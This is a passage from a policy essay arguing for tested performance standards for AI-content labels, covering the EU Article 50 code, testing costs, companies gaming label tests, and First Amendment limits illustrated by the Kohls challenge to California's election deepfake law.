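
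Whoever controls a label's design should be required to test it. That means platforms for their own labels, although Article 50 does not currently make them responsible, and the Commission's AI Office for the EU icon. The AI Office has said it will publish the methods and findings of its user tests.

Designs need testing after launch as well as before. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but people in the app-store experiment became much less careful within three weeks. A platform could run the full test before launch, after any major change to its layout and once a year. In between, it could ask randomly chosen users a short recognition question every three months. Results from long-standing users should decide whether a design passes, because newcomers have not yet had time to start ignoring the label.

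### Objections to performance standards

Cost is the most obvious objection. Paying 3,200 people $15 an hour for 15 minutes each comes to $12,000. Recruitment, software and analysis would probably cost several times that. A local newspaper cannot afford this, but a large platform easily can, and a fine of 3% of turnover would cost the platform far more.

Small publishers need a way to comply without testing. The regulator could let them copy any design that has already passed, at the same relative size and in the same position. For them, the performance standard would become a form rule with dimensions taken from an experiment. The EU Code already works partly like this, because a publisher who uses the EU icon meets the design requirements and only has to place it properly. A design that passed in a feed might still fail above a long article, so the approval should state the setting in which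 the design passed.

Companies could also game the test by choosing dull pictures that leave people's eyes free to wander to the label, or by passing with a bold label and then making it fainter. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests were running. Checks on the road helped expose this. The equivalent checks for labels are the recognition survey of real users and dated screenshots of what the platform displayed.

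A company could meet the noticing standard without cheating and still make disclosure worse. Covering every AI-made post with a full-screen notice would bring the noticing rate close to 100%, but it would also annoy people and teach them to dismiss the notices unread. The standard therefore needs a second measure, such as a minimum share of people who can say what the label means, and a limit on how many posts a platform may cover with full-screen notices.

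A more conspicuous label would also do more harm to honest publishers, because readers trust accurate content less when they see that AI helped to make it. Narrowing the rule's scope is a better way to reduce this harm than making the label less noticeable. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers only material that would falsely appear authentic, so a cartoon needs no deepfake label.

The most difficult objection in the United States is constitutional, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of rules that require advertisers to state plain facts, if the burden is not excessive, but they are much stricter about political speech.

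A 2024 California law shows the danger of a strict size requirement. It required a label on certain altered election material, even parody, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Federal judge John Mendez found that a label of the required size would fill the video's whole screen. He blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025.

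A performance standard could meet the same objection, since a label that 80% of people notice may have to compete with the speaker's message. Its defenders can reply that the speaker may choose the least intrusive design that works, and that the government can use test results to show that a smaller label would fail, which California could not do for its lettering rule. They can add that "AI-generated" states a fact rather than a judgement like "misleading". A platform can also put the label beside the video instead of over the speaker's picture, though it might then object that the government is compelling the platform's speech. American courts have yet to rule on a standard that requires a set percentage of people to notice an AI label. A state that wants to try one would face less legal risk with commercial advertising, which New York already regulates, than with election videos.
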